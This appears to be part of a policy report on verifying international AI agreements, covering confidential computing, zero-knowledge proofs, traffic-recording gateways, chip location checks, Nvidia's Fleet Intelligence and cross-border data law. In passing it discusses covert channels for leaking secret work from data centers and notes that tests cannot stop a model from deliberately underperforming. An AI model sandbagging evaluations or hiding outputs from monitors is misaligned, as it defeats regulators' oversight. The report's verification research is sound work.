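Both sides must trust the chip's designer and manufacturer. The evidence also depends on an up-to-date list of approved software, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) points out. If the list is out of date, a chip's report could be accurate and still lead a verifier to accept software with a known security flaw.

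Confidential computing is already a commercial technology. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have introduced or announced versions for AI chips, and the UK AI Security Institute has piloted it with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests. Training is harder to protect than a single test because it spreads a model over many machines. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical to train today's large models entirely inside protected environments.

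### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The verifier does not need to trust the prover's hardware. The prover first publishes a commitment, a value that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. It then runs the model and produces a proof that the output came from the committed weights. A prover that used different weights would have almost no chance of producing a valid proof.

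The verifier can check a language model's calculation without repeating all of it. Most of that calculation is multiplying large tables of numbers. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) describes a way to check each multiplication by combining the table's entries with random multipliers. If any entry is wrong, the combined result will almost certainly be wrong too. The system proves each piece of the calculation separately and merges the proofs into one.

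Proofs now work for much larger models than they did two years ago. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes zkLLM as the first system able to prove inference, the running of a finished model, for a model with 13 billion parameters. By late 2026, FlashProve had done so for a model with 400 billion, according to *FlashProve-Next* (2026). In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) reduced the time needed to prove how well a fixed model performs on text that an auditor chooses.

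| System | Model size (parameters) | What the figure covers | Proving time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | Inference on 2,048 tokens | Under 15 minutes | *Toward Web 4.0* |
| zkPyTorch | 8 billion | One token | 150 seconds | *Toward Web 4.0* |
| ZK-DeepSeek | 671 billion | One early component of the model | 4,823 seconds | Wang |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | Main operations on 512 tokens, measured separately and added up | 131 seconds | Liang and colleagues |
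| FlashProve | 400 billion | Processing a prompt | About 72 times the normal time per GPU | *FlashProve-Next* |

The figures are not directly comparable, because the systems used different hardware and proved different things. Wang used a single workstation and timed only some components, so there is no total time for the 671-billion-parameter model. Liang and colleagues used made-up numbers in tables of the right size, not the weights of a real model.

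FlashProve's overhead would be acceptable for an occasional test. If a safety test normally took 100 GPU-hours, the proof would take about 7,200. But proving every answer to every user would require a company to multiply its computing capacity. *Beyond Training* (2026) therefore rates proofs of inference as still needing research and development, and notes that none of the four vendors it studied sells them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls current systems early-stage infrastructure, not a replacement for ordinary model serving.

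The model in the proof may also differ slightly from the one that customers use. Proof systems work with whole numbers, so researchers round the weights first. FlashProve used a version with weights rounded to 4 bits. Its proof reveals the basic dimensions of the model's design and does not cover hidden prompts or hidden reasoning, which many commercial services use.

Proving a whole training run takes far more computation. Liang and colleagues report that an earlier system, Kaizen, needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image model with 10 million parameters. Even if someone could prove training with FlashProve's overhead, the proof for a 90-day run on 15,000 H100s would occupy the same chips for almost 18 years. For now, zero-knowledge proofs are better suited for showing how a finished model behaves than for showing how much compute its training used.

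Checking only part of the calculation is much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares a method that takes only milliseconds with zkLLM, which took 388 seconds to prove inference with a 7-billion-parameter model. In the faster method, the prover commits to all the intermediate results and then reveals those along a path through the network. But if the verifier doesn't have the model, the prover must also reveal the weights on that path, so each check discloses a small part of the model.

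### Re-running samples of the work

A verifier can also check a training run by repeating small parts of it. During training, the developer regularly saves the state of the model and sends the verifier a hash of each saved file. The verifier can't reconstruct the file from the hash, but it can tell if the developer later changes the file. After the run, the verifier picks random sections. A trusted machine loads the state from the start of each section, repeats the calculations and compares the result with the state saved at the end of that section.

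Jin and colleagues built a system like this, called AFTUNE, for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model they are not allowed to see. It divides the work into blocks, each of which might cover four of the model's layers over three training steps. The fine-tuning runs on ordinary GPUs, and a TEE later repeats the chosen blocks. The TEE holds only one block at a time, so it can have far less memory than the whole model would need. The customer learns whether the company followed the agreed procedure, while the weights stay with the company.

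A regulator could take the customer's place in AFTUNE, but the customer supplies the training data and so already knows it. If a regulator were checking a developer's own run, the developer would have to load the data into the TEE in encrypted form so that the regulator saw only the result.

If 1% of the blocks are false, checking 300 random ones gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one, whether the run has 100,000 blocks or 10 million. A single false block among millions would probably go undetected. Sampling is therefore better for enforcing a limit on total compute, which takes many false blocks to break, than for enforcing a ban on a single dangerous document in the training data.

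Re-running also has technical problems. The same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware, so the verifier has to allow a margin of error, which a cheating developer might exploit. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer could also invent a consistent history for a training run that never took place. Researchers have proposed extra tests to catch such forgeries, but new kinds might get past them.

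Even a perfect re-run shows only that the declared work is genuine. To rule out a second, undeclared training run on the same chips, a verifier would also have to account for the rest of the chips' time, for example with power sensors or records of network traffic.

### Recording a data center's traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, June 2026) presents a design for a "secure gateway" for data centers that serve language models to customers. The gateway would sit on every cable between the data center and the outside world.

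The gateway hashes each message that enters or leaves and sends the verifier only the hash. The developer stores the messages. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random, and the developer sends the matching messages to a secure facility. Computers there rerun the declared model and check that its outputs match those in the messages. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

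A developer might try to smuggle out the results of secret work in ordinary traffic, for example by encoding them in the timing of messages or in technical fields that computers normally fill with arbitrary numbers. To prevent this, the gateway would send messages on at controlled times and replace the arbitrary numbers with random ones. Both sides would help generate these, so neither could choose them.

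The developer also needs to know that the gateway isn't sending the developer's secrets to the verifier. The design uses an optical splitter, a passive component that divides the light in a fiber, to give the developer a copy of everything the verifier receives. The developer can calculate the hashes itself and confirm that the gateway is sending nothing else. Each side relies on some components of its own, but the two sides don't have to trust a common processor.

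Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built the gateway. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The gateway makes it harder to get the results of secret work out of a data center, but it does not prevent the work. Guards would have to stop people from carrying storage drives out or adding a hidden cable. The design also does not solve the problem of messages hidden in users' prompts, since prompts can contain almost any text.

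Baker and colleagues also describe taps inside the data center, between servers or even individual chips. These could show more directly what the chips were doing, but they would have to handle much more data and would capture more of the developer's secrets. The strongest versions would require new hardware around the chips.

### A data center that both sides have inspected

Re-running samples and checking recorded traffic both require a place that can receive the developer's secrets and release only a result. Baker and colleagues propose a small "trusted cluster" for this. The verifier supplies and protects the computers, so it can trust the results. The developer controls what leaves the building by limiting outgoing data, supervising the operators, blocking radio signals and checking that nobody leaves with a storage device. The information barriers designed for nuclear inspections have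 a similar purpose.

The cluster can be small because it processes only samples and tests. The prover can also calculate the maximum amount of information that could leak. A thousand pass-or-fail results contain at most 1,000 bits, while a model with 400 billion parameters takes up 1.6 trillion bits even at 4 bits per parameter. The results could still reveal something about the model's abilities, so both sides should agree on the tests or at least limit their number.

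Harack and colleagues propose a similar "mutually verified data center", possibly in a neutral place, along with simple verification devices in ordinary data centers. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". They argue that governments can often make up for missing technology by allowing more physical inspections.

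### One safety test for a foreign regulator

Suppose a country requires foreign developers to test a model for dangerous biological knowledge before offering it to residents. The regulator wants to know that the developer tested the same model that users will get. The developer wants to keep the model's weights secret. The regulator also wants to keep the test questions secret, because the developer could train the model to do badly on them, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns.

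Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype for this kind of problem using TEEs. The procedure would work as follows:

1. Both sides inspect the software that will run the test.
2. The software starts inside a TEE, and each side checks the attestation to confirm that it is the version they inspected.
3. The developer uploads the encrypted model, and the regulator uploads the encrypted questions.
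4. The TEE runs the test and signs a statement that links the hashes of the model and the test to the score. The statement goes into a public log.
5. When the developer offers the model to users, it runs the service in another TEE. This one hashes the model as it loads and stops if the hash doesn't match the one in the log.
6. Users can request a signed statement that their answer came from the tested model.

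The regulator learns the score and can use the service like any other customer to confirm that the developer has not swapped the model. The developer never sees the questions, and the weights never leave the protected environments in readable form.

The prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on Amazon's servers. Running it cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary GPU, and was about 100 times slower. Most of this gap came from using general-purpose processors, as the protection itself only about doubled the cost. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to be as little as fivefold on GPUs with confidential computing.

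They also had to compress the model to fit it into memory, which lowered its score on a general-knowledge test from 59% to 51%. A TEE can certify that a compressed model came from a particular original, but not that the two behave alike, so a regulator should insist on testing the version that users get.

The developer could instead use a zero-knowledge proof. In the method of Liang and colleagues, the developer would commit to the model's weights before seeing the regulator's questions, so it could not adjust the model to suit them. At their estimated speed for a 13-billion-parameter model, a proof covering 500 passages of 512 tokens would take about 18 hours on one GPU. The regulator could check the proof without trusting any of the developer's chips.

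This method has its own disadvantages. The developer sees the questions after committing, so the regulator can't safely reuse them for the next model. The model's design also has to be public. The proof measures the probability the model assigns to a given text, such as a refusal. It doesn't have the model write and defend its own answer. The developer would also need separate proofs, perhaps for a random sample of answers, to show that users were getting the model it had committed to.

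Neither method can make a poor test informative or stop a model from deliberately underperforming. Ruiloba Portilla also notes that changing a system's standing instructions can drastically change its behavior. A hash of the weights alone would not detect this, so the hash should also cover those instructions and any safety filters.

### When rivals don't trust each other's chips

The worked example is plausible between friendly countries that both trust the chip maker. An agreement between the US and China would be harder to verify. If China used Huawei chips, American officials might suspect that the chips were designed to sign false statements. If it used Nvidia chips, Chinese officials might fear that a hidden feature would leak their data. A chip can contain tens of billions of transistors, and altering a few could undermine its security.

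Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey which concludes that no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. A software update can't fix a flaw in the physical circuits. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million insecure H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Existing security features also have a worrying record. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module with a high security certification. By Intel's count, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and related technologies in 2024. People with physical access to the machines have broken current protected environments, and under an international agreement the prover would normally have that access.

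One response is to run the same test on several companies' chips. Schnabl and colleagues note that each side could then rely on the results from the chipmaker it trusted. This makes the result more credible but increases the risk of a leak, because a single broken TEE could expose the model.

A better approach is to reduce what the two sides have to trust. In the trusted cluster, the verifier brings its own chips and the prover controls what data leaves. With the gateway, the developer can see everything the verifier receives. Where both sides have to rely on the same device, Baker and colleagues suggest making its design simple and open and having inspectors take apart a random sample. Both steps are much easier for a device that only computes hashes than for an AI chip.

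### How soon could this work?

Baker and colleagues drew on 18 expert interviews and found a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they identified. But they expect that provers can get around the chip-based and device-based layers until researchers make substantial progress. The open problems they list include tamper-proof server enclosures, suitable network taps and reliable ways to analyze the recorded traffic.

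Harack and colleagues similarly conclude that rules about data-center computing can't be verified today but probably could be within a few years of serious effort. They expect detailed rules for AI weapons to remain very difficult to verify because the devices move around and their uses are so sensitive.

Harack and colleagues are optimistic about data centers even under difficult assumptions. They assume that developers can train efficiently across many small sites, that algorithms may improve quickly, that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover even that work. Baker and colleagues, by contrast, leave small-scale computing out of their analysis. The more uncertain assumption in Harack and colleagues' forecast is political, because "serious effort" means that governments pay for the equipment and let others install it.

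*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a study from April 2026, appears more pessimistic. It rated 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale, from "currently deployable" to "speculative", and found that those most needed for treaties were the least mature. For meters built into AI chips, it cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough of the chips are in use, or five and a half to eight years in total.

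The two timelines differ mainly because they describe different equipment. Harack and colleagues rely on separate devices that governments could add to existing data centers, while chip-based meters require a new generation of chips. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that one type of add-on device could be ready in less than two years and fitted to existing chips. Such estimates are often too short because they cover design and testing more than negotiation and installation, but they are still a reason to develop add-on devices first.

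The April 2026 study also argues for a lower security standard. Tamper-proof equipment may be impossible, but inspectors could rely on equipment that shows when someone has tampered with it. A government that broke a seal would then have to explain why, even if inspectors could not tell what it had done.

### What a standard could specify now

A first standard could cover tests like the one in the worked example, between countries that accept the same hardware. It would not have to choose between TEEs and zero-knowledge proofs, because both need some of the same rules:

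- **Model identity.** Which files the hash covers, including standing instructions and safety filters, and which changes require a new test.
- **Order of events.** The developer commits to the model before it learns the questions.
- **Evidence.** What a signed statement contains and who checks it. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, already defines the roles in attestation, as Ruiloba Portilla explains.
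- **Hardware.** Which TEEs are acceptable, how recent their software must be, and how regulators withdraw approval after someone finds a flaw.
- **Output.** How much information may leave the protected environment, and who receives it.

A standard could also specify how often developers save and hash the state of a training run and how long they keep the files. This would be useful even before a trusted cluster exists to re-run training from them, because a developer can't create reliable hashes of a run afterward. The files would include copies of the weights at many stages of training, so developers would have to protect them from theft for as long as they kept them.

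Standards bodies should wait before prescribing a network tap, a proof of a whole training run or a meter inside AI chips, since nobody has yet shown that these work at the scale of a frontier data center. Governments could instead pay for prototypes and invite outside experts to break them. Rival governments would need to take part in that work, because neither is likely to trust a device that only the other has tested.

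## Can chips be located without tracking their users?

Inspectors can check a training run or a model only at data centers they know about, so they miss chips that smugglers have moved to an unknown site. Location verification checks where a chip is without relying only on its owner's word. In its narrowest form, it requires no information about what the chip is computing or who is using it, but the main commercial tool collects much more than location.

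### How delay limits distance

The most promising method times a signal between the chip and a server at a known place. The server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long the round trip took. The signature shows which chip answered, and nobody can prepare the answer in advance because the number is new each time.

Light in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond (ms), and the signal has to travel both ways:

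maximum distance = round-trip delay in ms × 200 km ÷ 2

If the answer takes 1 ms, the chip is at most about 100 km away. The table applies the formula to a server in Singapore.

| Round-trip delay | Maximum distance from Singapore | Could the chip be in China? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 ms | 30 km | No |
| 1 ms | 100 km | No |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | No |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | Yes |

An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, but can't make it seem closer than the signal's speed allows. A short delay is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, while a long delay proves very little.

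Real networks give looser limits because cables rarely run straight and because routers and the chip take time to process the message. Suppose a chip is 100 km from the server, but the cable between them is 150 km long. The signal's round trip through the cable takes 1.5 ms. If processing adds 0.5 ms, the total is 2 ms, which shows only that the chip is within 200 km. A cautious verifier might also allow for a radio link, which carries signals at about 300 km per millisecond, and so set the limit at 300 km.

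The online post *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* notes that busy networks also cause false alarms. The server can reduce these by repeating the query and using the shortest delay, because congestion only slows the signal.

It is harder to tell which country a chip is in when it is near a border. A 1 ms delay from a server in Singapore means the chip is within 100 km, which rules out China but not the nearby parts of Malaysia and Indonesia. A circle of 200 km around Hanoi includes part of southern China. Using servers in several places can narrow down the location, but may not settle cases close to a border.

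*Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found that locating chips by timing their replies is less precise than GPS but harder to fake. The method's main weakness is that it relies on a secret key stored on the chip. Someone who extracted the key from a smuggled chip could put it on an ordinary computer in a permitted country, which would answer in the chip's place. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each GPU by its hardware characteristics instead of a stored key. Their prototype recognized up to 100% of previously seen GPUs, but only in small-scale tests.

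### What location reveals about smuggling

The most thorough comparison of methods is *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Feldgoise told Tavenner that they considered five approaches: in-person inspections, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory software, and geolocation. Geolocation can use GPS, the layout of the networks a chip connects to, or signal delay, a method CSET calls ping-based verification.

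They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

The researchers then compared the costs of the two remaining methods in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks. This result doesn't depend on a single estimate of how common smuggling is or what an inspector costs, but it comes from a simulation, not a field trial. According to CSET's *Export Controls*, the researchers concluded that the best system would probably combine ping-based checks with a small number of inspections. Inspectors could follow up on suspicious results and visit data centers without an internet connection.

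Ping-based checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to CSET figures in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Singapore from Shanghai, but not to reliably distinguish two data centers in the same city. Because of this imprecision, a check can confirm a chip's region without revealing the address of a sensitive site.

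A chip that is detected in the wrong place or stops responding to location checks gives investigators a lead, but it doesn't prove smuggling, since the chip might be broken, in storage or offline for security reasons. These leads would still help BIS, the US export-control agency, which now relies on trade data, intelligence, tips and occasional overseas visits. Location checks would also make smuggling more expensive, because smugglers would have to defeat them. Feldgoise thinks this would deter some smuggling but that nobody can know how much.

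A chip's location does not show who is using it. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats location, user and use as three separate things to verify. The Singapore cloud company Megaspeed had chips in Malaysia that would have passed every location check while companies in China used them. Location checks might still have helped to find the company's roughly 50,000 unaccounted-for GPUs. Regulators therefore need customer records to oversee rentals as well as location checks to find missing chips.

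### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are cloud companies that specialize in renting out GPUs. The software lets these companies verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia also said it would continue to visit customers' sites after delivery to check that the chips were still there.

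Nvidia moved from an optional tool to a mandatory one in about a year. In December 2025, Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* reported that the company had privately demonstrated software that could indicate which country a chip was in. Installing it would be optional for customers. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to join a monitoring program to become official Nvidia partners.

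Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, but Nvidia did not give the total number in use, so the share covered is unclear. The software is free, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), so operators mainly give up staff time and information.

Operators who use Nvidia's GPU fleet platform give up a good deal of information. A program on each server streams measurements to a cloud service that Nvidia manages. The measurements cover processors, connections between chips, network equipment, power and heat, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform*. Operators can view current and past readings, but Nvidia's service stores them. The program can read a server's settings but not change them, and its code is open, so operators can inspect what it sends.

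Locating chips is only one use of this system. Nvidia presents it mainly as a way to keep large groups of GPUs working efficiently. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software estimates location from server measurements and communication delay, but Nvidia did not explain the method in its announcement.

The strength of the evidence also depends on the chip's age. Fleet Intelligence can monitor GPUs from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but supports attestation only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. A regulator would have less reason to trust a report about an H100.

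As Voltgrid News pointed out, Nvidia has not announced:

- when neoclouds must comply
- which generations of GPU the requirement covers
- what happens to operators that refuse
- whether BIS will receive data outside audits.

### Is it a good model for a common standard?

Fleet Intelligence shows that a chip maker can run some form of location reporting on many GPUs. This weakens one of the chip industry's arguments against mandatory checks. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking rules in the proposed Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Nvidia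 did not put this in writing or respond to requests for comment.

The software also doesn't need to read customers' code, training data or model weights. But it collects some of the same kinds of readings, including power draw and temperature, that Rahman and Tajdari used to distinguish training from other work. Nobody has shown that Fleet Intelligence's readings are detailed enough to make that distinction. If they are, Nvidia could learn when an operator's customers were training large models.

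The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports mandatory location checks, argues that the checks pose little threat to privacy because chip companies already collect far more revealing data on temperature and power. This is a good argument for a standalone location check, but it doesn't support combining the check with that more revealing data, as Fleet Intelligence does.

Control of the system is a bigger obstacle. Nvidia, an American company, sells the chips, writes the software, runs the service and stores the readings, and an American agency audits the results. Nvidia also has a cloud service, DGX Cloud, so some operators would be sending details of their business to a competitor. The requirement exempts American neoclouds, and Nvidia has announced no role for the governments of the countries where the chips are. The software doesn't cover chips from Google, AMD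 or Huawei.

### Objections from operators and from China

*Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, an opinion article in Tech Policy Press, argues that mandatory tracking could create new security weaknesses. It also argues that legitimate firms would pay for unproven systems and deal with false alarms, while sophisticated smugglers kept operating. If a check wrongly flagged only 0.1% of 100,000 GPUs, operators would have to explain 100 cases.

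This objection is stronger against automatic penalties than against using the results as leads. CSET's researchers accept that some smugglers will evade the checks, but think it is worthwhile to force them to spend money on evasion. The strength of the security objection depends on the design, because a program that only answers location queries gives hackers less to attack than one that continuously reports on the whole server.

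China's objections concern sovereignty and hidden functions. In the summer of 2025, its cyberspace regulator called Nvidia to a meeting about "serious security issues" with its chips. The dispute concerned the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. According to a news report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), the regulator said that American AI experts, whom it did not name, had revealed that the chips could track their location and be shut down remotely. The regulator's statement did not cite a technical examination of the chips.

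Nvidia replied that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). It argued that no backdoor is good because hackers could exploit any secret access. When it previewed its monitoring service that December, it again said the service included no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Previews GPU Fleet Monitoring Service for AI Data Centers*.

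There is no public evidence that Nvidia's chips contain the hidden functions the Chinese regulator described, but Chinese officials have reason to worry about future measures. The early IAPS study suggested that regulators might eventually use additional on-chip mechanisms to remotely lock or slow chips in restricted places. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai warns that the US could demand monitoring of chips sold to China throughout their working lives. Nvidia's assurances describe its current products, and the rapid change from optional to mandatory software shows that its policies can change under political pressure.

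### What would make a location check acceptable abroad?

A common standard could keep only the useful part of Fleet Intelligence, a signed answer about a chip's location. Foreign operators and governments would probably want at least four safeguards.

The specification should be published so that any chip maker can build the check and any qualified organization can run a server. It would list everything a chip may send. A random number and a signature are only a few hundred bytes, so an operator could block all other traffic between the chip and the verifier. The specification could also limit how often servers query each chip. Monthly queries would probably be enough to catch most smuggling, and would reveal much less than continuous measurements.

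**Independent audit.** Experts whom both the exporting and host countries accept could examine the software, the servers and how manufacturers store keys. This would address many operators' concerns but could not prove that a chip has no hidden circuit. Blocking other traffic limits what such a circuit could send out, though it might not prevent a hidden shutdown command.

The regulator would learn each chip's location only by country, as one of three answers: in a permitted country, outside it, or unclear. The verifier would keep the delay measurements to itself and delete them unless there was a dispute. Near borders, permitted regions might work better than single countries. The answers would still need protection, because anyone who collected them for every chip could estimate a country's total stock of compute.

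A single server's operator could falsely accuse an owner by reporting a long delay, or protect a smuggler by reporting a short one. A standard could require short delays from two servers run by different parties, such as the exporting country and the host country. If one server reported a long delay, the owner could use others to show where the chip was.

Malaysia and the US would be more plausible first partners for such a system than China and the US. Malaysia has its own export permits to enforce, so it has reason to know when chips leave. China has less to gain from checks designed to keep chips out of its territory. It might be more interested if the same standard applied to exports of Chinese chips and Chinese organizations ran some of the servers.

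## Whose law governs the records, and who may see them?

A report on a large customer has to identify who is using the chips, which a location check can leave out. Suppose a French developer rents 15,000 H100s for 90 days from an American compute provider, in a data center in Japan, and the US government wants a report on the training run. France can claim authority over the records because the customer is French, Japan because the machines are there, and the United States because the company holding the records is American.

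No current US law requires this report. The November 2026 remote-access rule covers companies from China and a few other places, and the Biden administration's reporting rules are gone. But Congress could pass a new reporting law, and US investigators and intelligence agencies can already demand some of the records for their own purposes.

### Personal data and company secrets

Different laws protect the customer's identity, the usage records and the stored model.

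| Record | Examples | Main protection in EU law | What US criminal investigators generally need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Company name, owners' passports, engineers' logins | GDPR, but only for the people | A subpoena for basic account and payment details |
| Usage records | Chips rented, hours, power readings | Contract and trade-secret law; GDPR if a record identifies a person | A subpoena for basic service records; a court order for the rest |
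| Stored model | Weights, code, training data | Contract and trade-secret law; GDPR for any personal data inside | A warrant |

The GDPR protects only personal data. It applies to the developer's staff records even in Japan, because the developer is established in the EU. A company's registration number, the number of chips it rents and its total operations are not personal data, so a short notice with only those facts, the dates and the name of a corporate parent would barely involve the GDPR, unless the ultimate owner is an individual. But the passports and home addresses that the provider collected to check the company's ownership are personal data.

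Companies rely mostly on contracts and trade-secret law to protect their secrets. The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive lets a company sue someone who unlawfully takes or leaks valuable information that it took reasonable steps to keep secret. It does not override laws that require disclosure to public authorities. Contracts have the same limit. According to Heim and colleagues, providers will not look at customers' data without permission unless they need to keep the cluster healthy or the law compels them. EU law may therefore protect personal data, such as an engineer's phone number, from a foreign government better than it protects trade secrets, such as a model's weights.

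A 1968 French law partly fills this gap. It restricts giving commercial and technical information to foreign authorities, including as evidence for foreign proceedings unless the request is made under a treaty. The law can apply to companies with an office in France, which may include the American provider. But US courts have long held that such laws do not prevent them from ordering a company to produce evidence.

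### The CLOUD Act

The CLOUD Act, the main US law on records held abroad, grew out of Microsoft's refusal to give American investigators the contents of an MSN email account stored in Ireland, as the Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement Access to Overseas Data Under the CLOUD Act* recounts. Congress passed the Act in March 2018, before the Supreme Court could decide the case. The Act requires providers to disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control" wherever they store it. Bitkower and Orpett note that this covers records about customers as well as the contents of messages.

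The data center's location in Japan therefore doesn't affect whether an American warrant applies, and neither would moving the files to Paris, as long as the American company still controlled them.

Investigators using the CLOUD Act still need a subpoena, court order or warrant under existing law, and a warrant requires probable cause to believe that the data contain evidence of a crime. The Act could help investigate a developer suspected of fraud or sanctions evasion, but training a large model is not a crime, and the Act does not entitle the US government to regular reports on law-abiding customers.

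The Act also allows executive agreements, under which investigators in one country can send orders directly to providers in the other. The U.S. Department of Justice said that a dramatic increase in requests for electronic evidence through the older system of mutual legal assistance had slowed responses. Often an investigation's only connection to the US was that an American company held the evidence.

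Britain signed the first CLOUD Act agreement in 2019. Twenty civil-society groups asked Congress to block it because they thought it did too little to protect privacy and due process, according to *cloud act* by EPIC, an American privacy group. EPIC wanted any cross-border access to include notice, approval by a judge and transparency. Australia also has an agreement, but neither France nor the EU appears to have one.

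This matters to the French developer because a provider can use the Act's special procedure for challenging an order that conflicts with a foreign country's law only if that country has an agreement with the United States. Without one, the provider has to rely on a US court's general willingness to weigh foreign interests. A French agreement would not authorize routine compute reports, though, because these agreements are for investigating serious crime.

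European governments also demand data from across borders. Since August 18, 2026, authorities in one EU country have been able to send binding orders to a provider in another (Judge-Raza, *EU e-Evidence*, 2026). The provider must meet strict deadlines (The Irish Times, *New EU rules on sharing of digital evidence put Ireland at centre*, 2026). The rules apply wherever the data are stored, so French investigators could seek records the American provider keeps in Japan. The US and the EU both accept that a government can order a company to produce data from abroad, but they disagree about when it can do so and who protects the people concerned.

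That disagreement has become more heated. In June 2026, the European Commission proposed four levels of sovereignty for cloud services used in sensitive government work. Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) reports that American providers could not legally meet these standards because of the CLOUD Act. A private French developer could still rent from an American company, since the proposal targets government work. On November 23, Secretary of State Marco Rubio ordered American diplomats to counter foreign concerns about the CLOUD Act, according to The News International's *US CLOUD Act sparks global concerns* (2026).

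### Intelligence laws in the US and China

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications without evidence of a crime. They collect communications from hundreds of thousands of people outside the US each year under this section, according to *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026). In 2024, Congress extended it to more companies with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, and these companies can include data centers.

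Congress let Section 702 lapse on June 12, 2026. Providers still had to comply, because a court authorizes collection under the section for a year at a time, and that authorization remains in force after the law lapses. A company that refuses risks a fine of $250,000 a day. A month after the lapse, lawmakers did not appear to be in a rush to renew it, according to Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026). Without a renewal, the authorization in force in June 2026 would expire by June 2027.

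If the provider were Chinese, Beijing could use its 2017 National Intelligence Law to demand the French developer's records, and a foreign customer would have little chance of learning about a request or contesting it.

China also restricts what data can leave the country. Its 2021 Data Security Law forbids organizations in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval. The Personal Information Protection Law has a similar rule for personal data, and companies need a government security assessment before they export "important data". A Chinese provider could therefore have to show the Chinese government a French customer's records, but would need that government's permission before showing French authorities the records of a Chinese customer.

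### When a foreign order conflicts with the GDPR

Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court or agency's order to hand over personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. A company may still have other legal grounds for the transfer, but these are narrow. One is an important public interest, but EU law or a member state's law must recognize that interest, so an American interest in AI safety is not enough by itself.

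Regular reporting would be harder to justify than a single disclosure. Guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which represents the EU's privacy regulators, limit large-scale, systematic transfers. Law360's *EU Privacy Board Urged To Confirm Limits On Tax Data Swaps* describes these limits in its coverage of a dispute over tax records. Breaking the transfer rules can cost a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

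The American provider could therefore face penalties in the United States for withholding the engineers' names and in Europe for sending them. It can avoid much of this conflict if the US government accepts a report without names. The conflict would remain in a criminal case where investigators want to know who logged in.

### Three agreements on EU-US transfers

The EU has generally prohibited exports of personal data since 1995, with exceptions for countries that protect the data adequately. It has tried three times to create such an exception for American companies.

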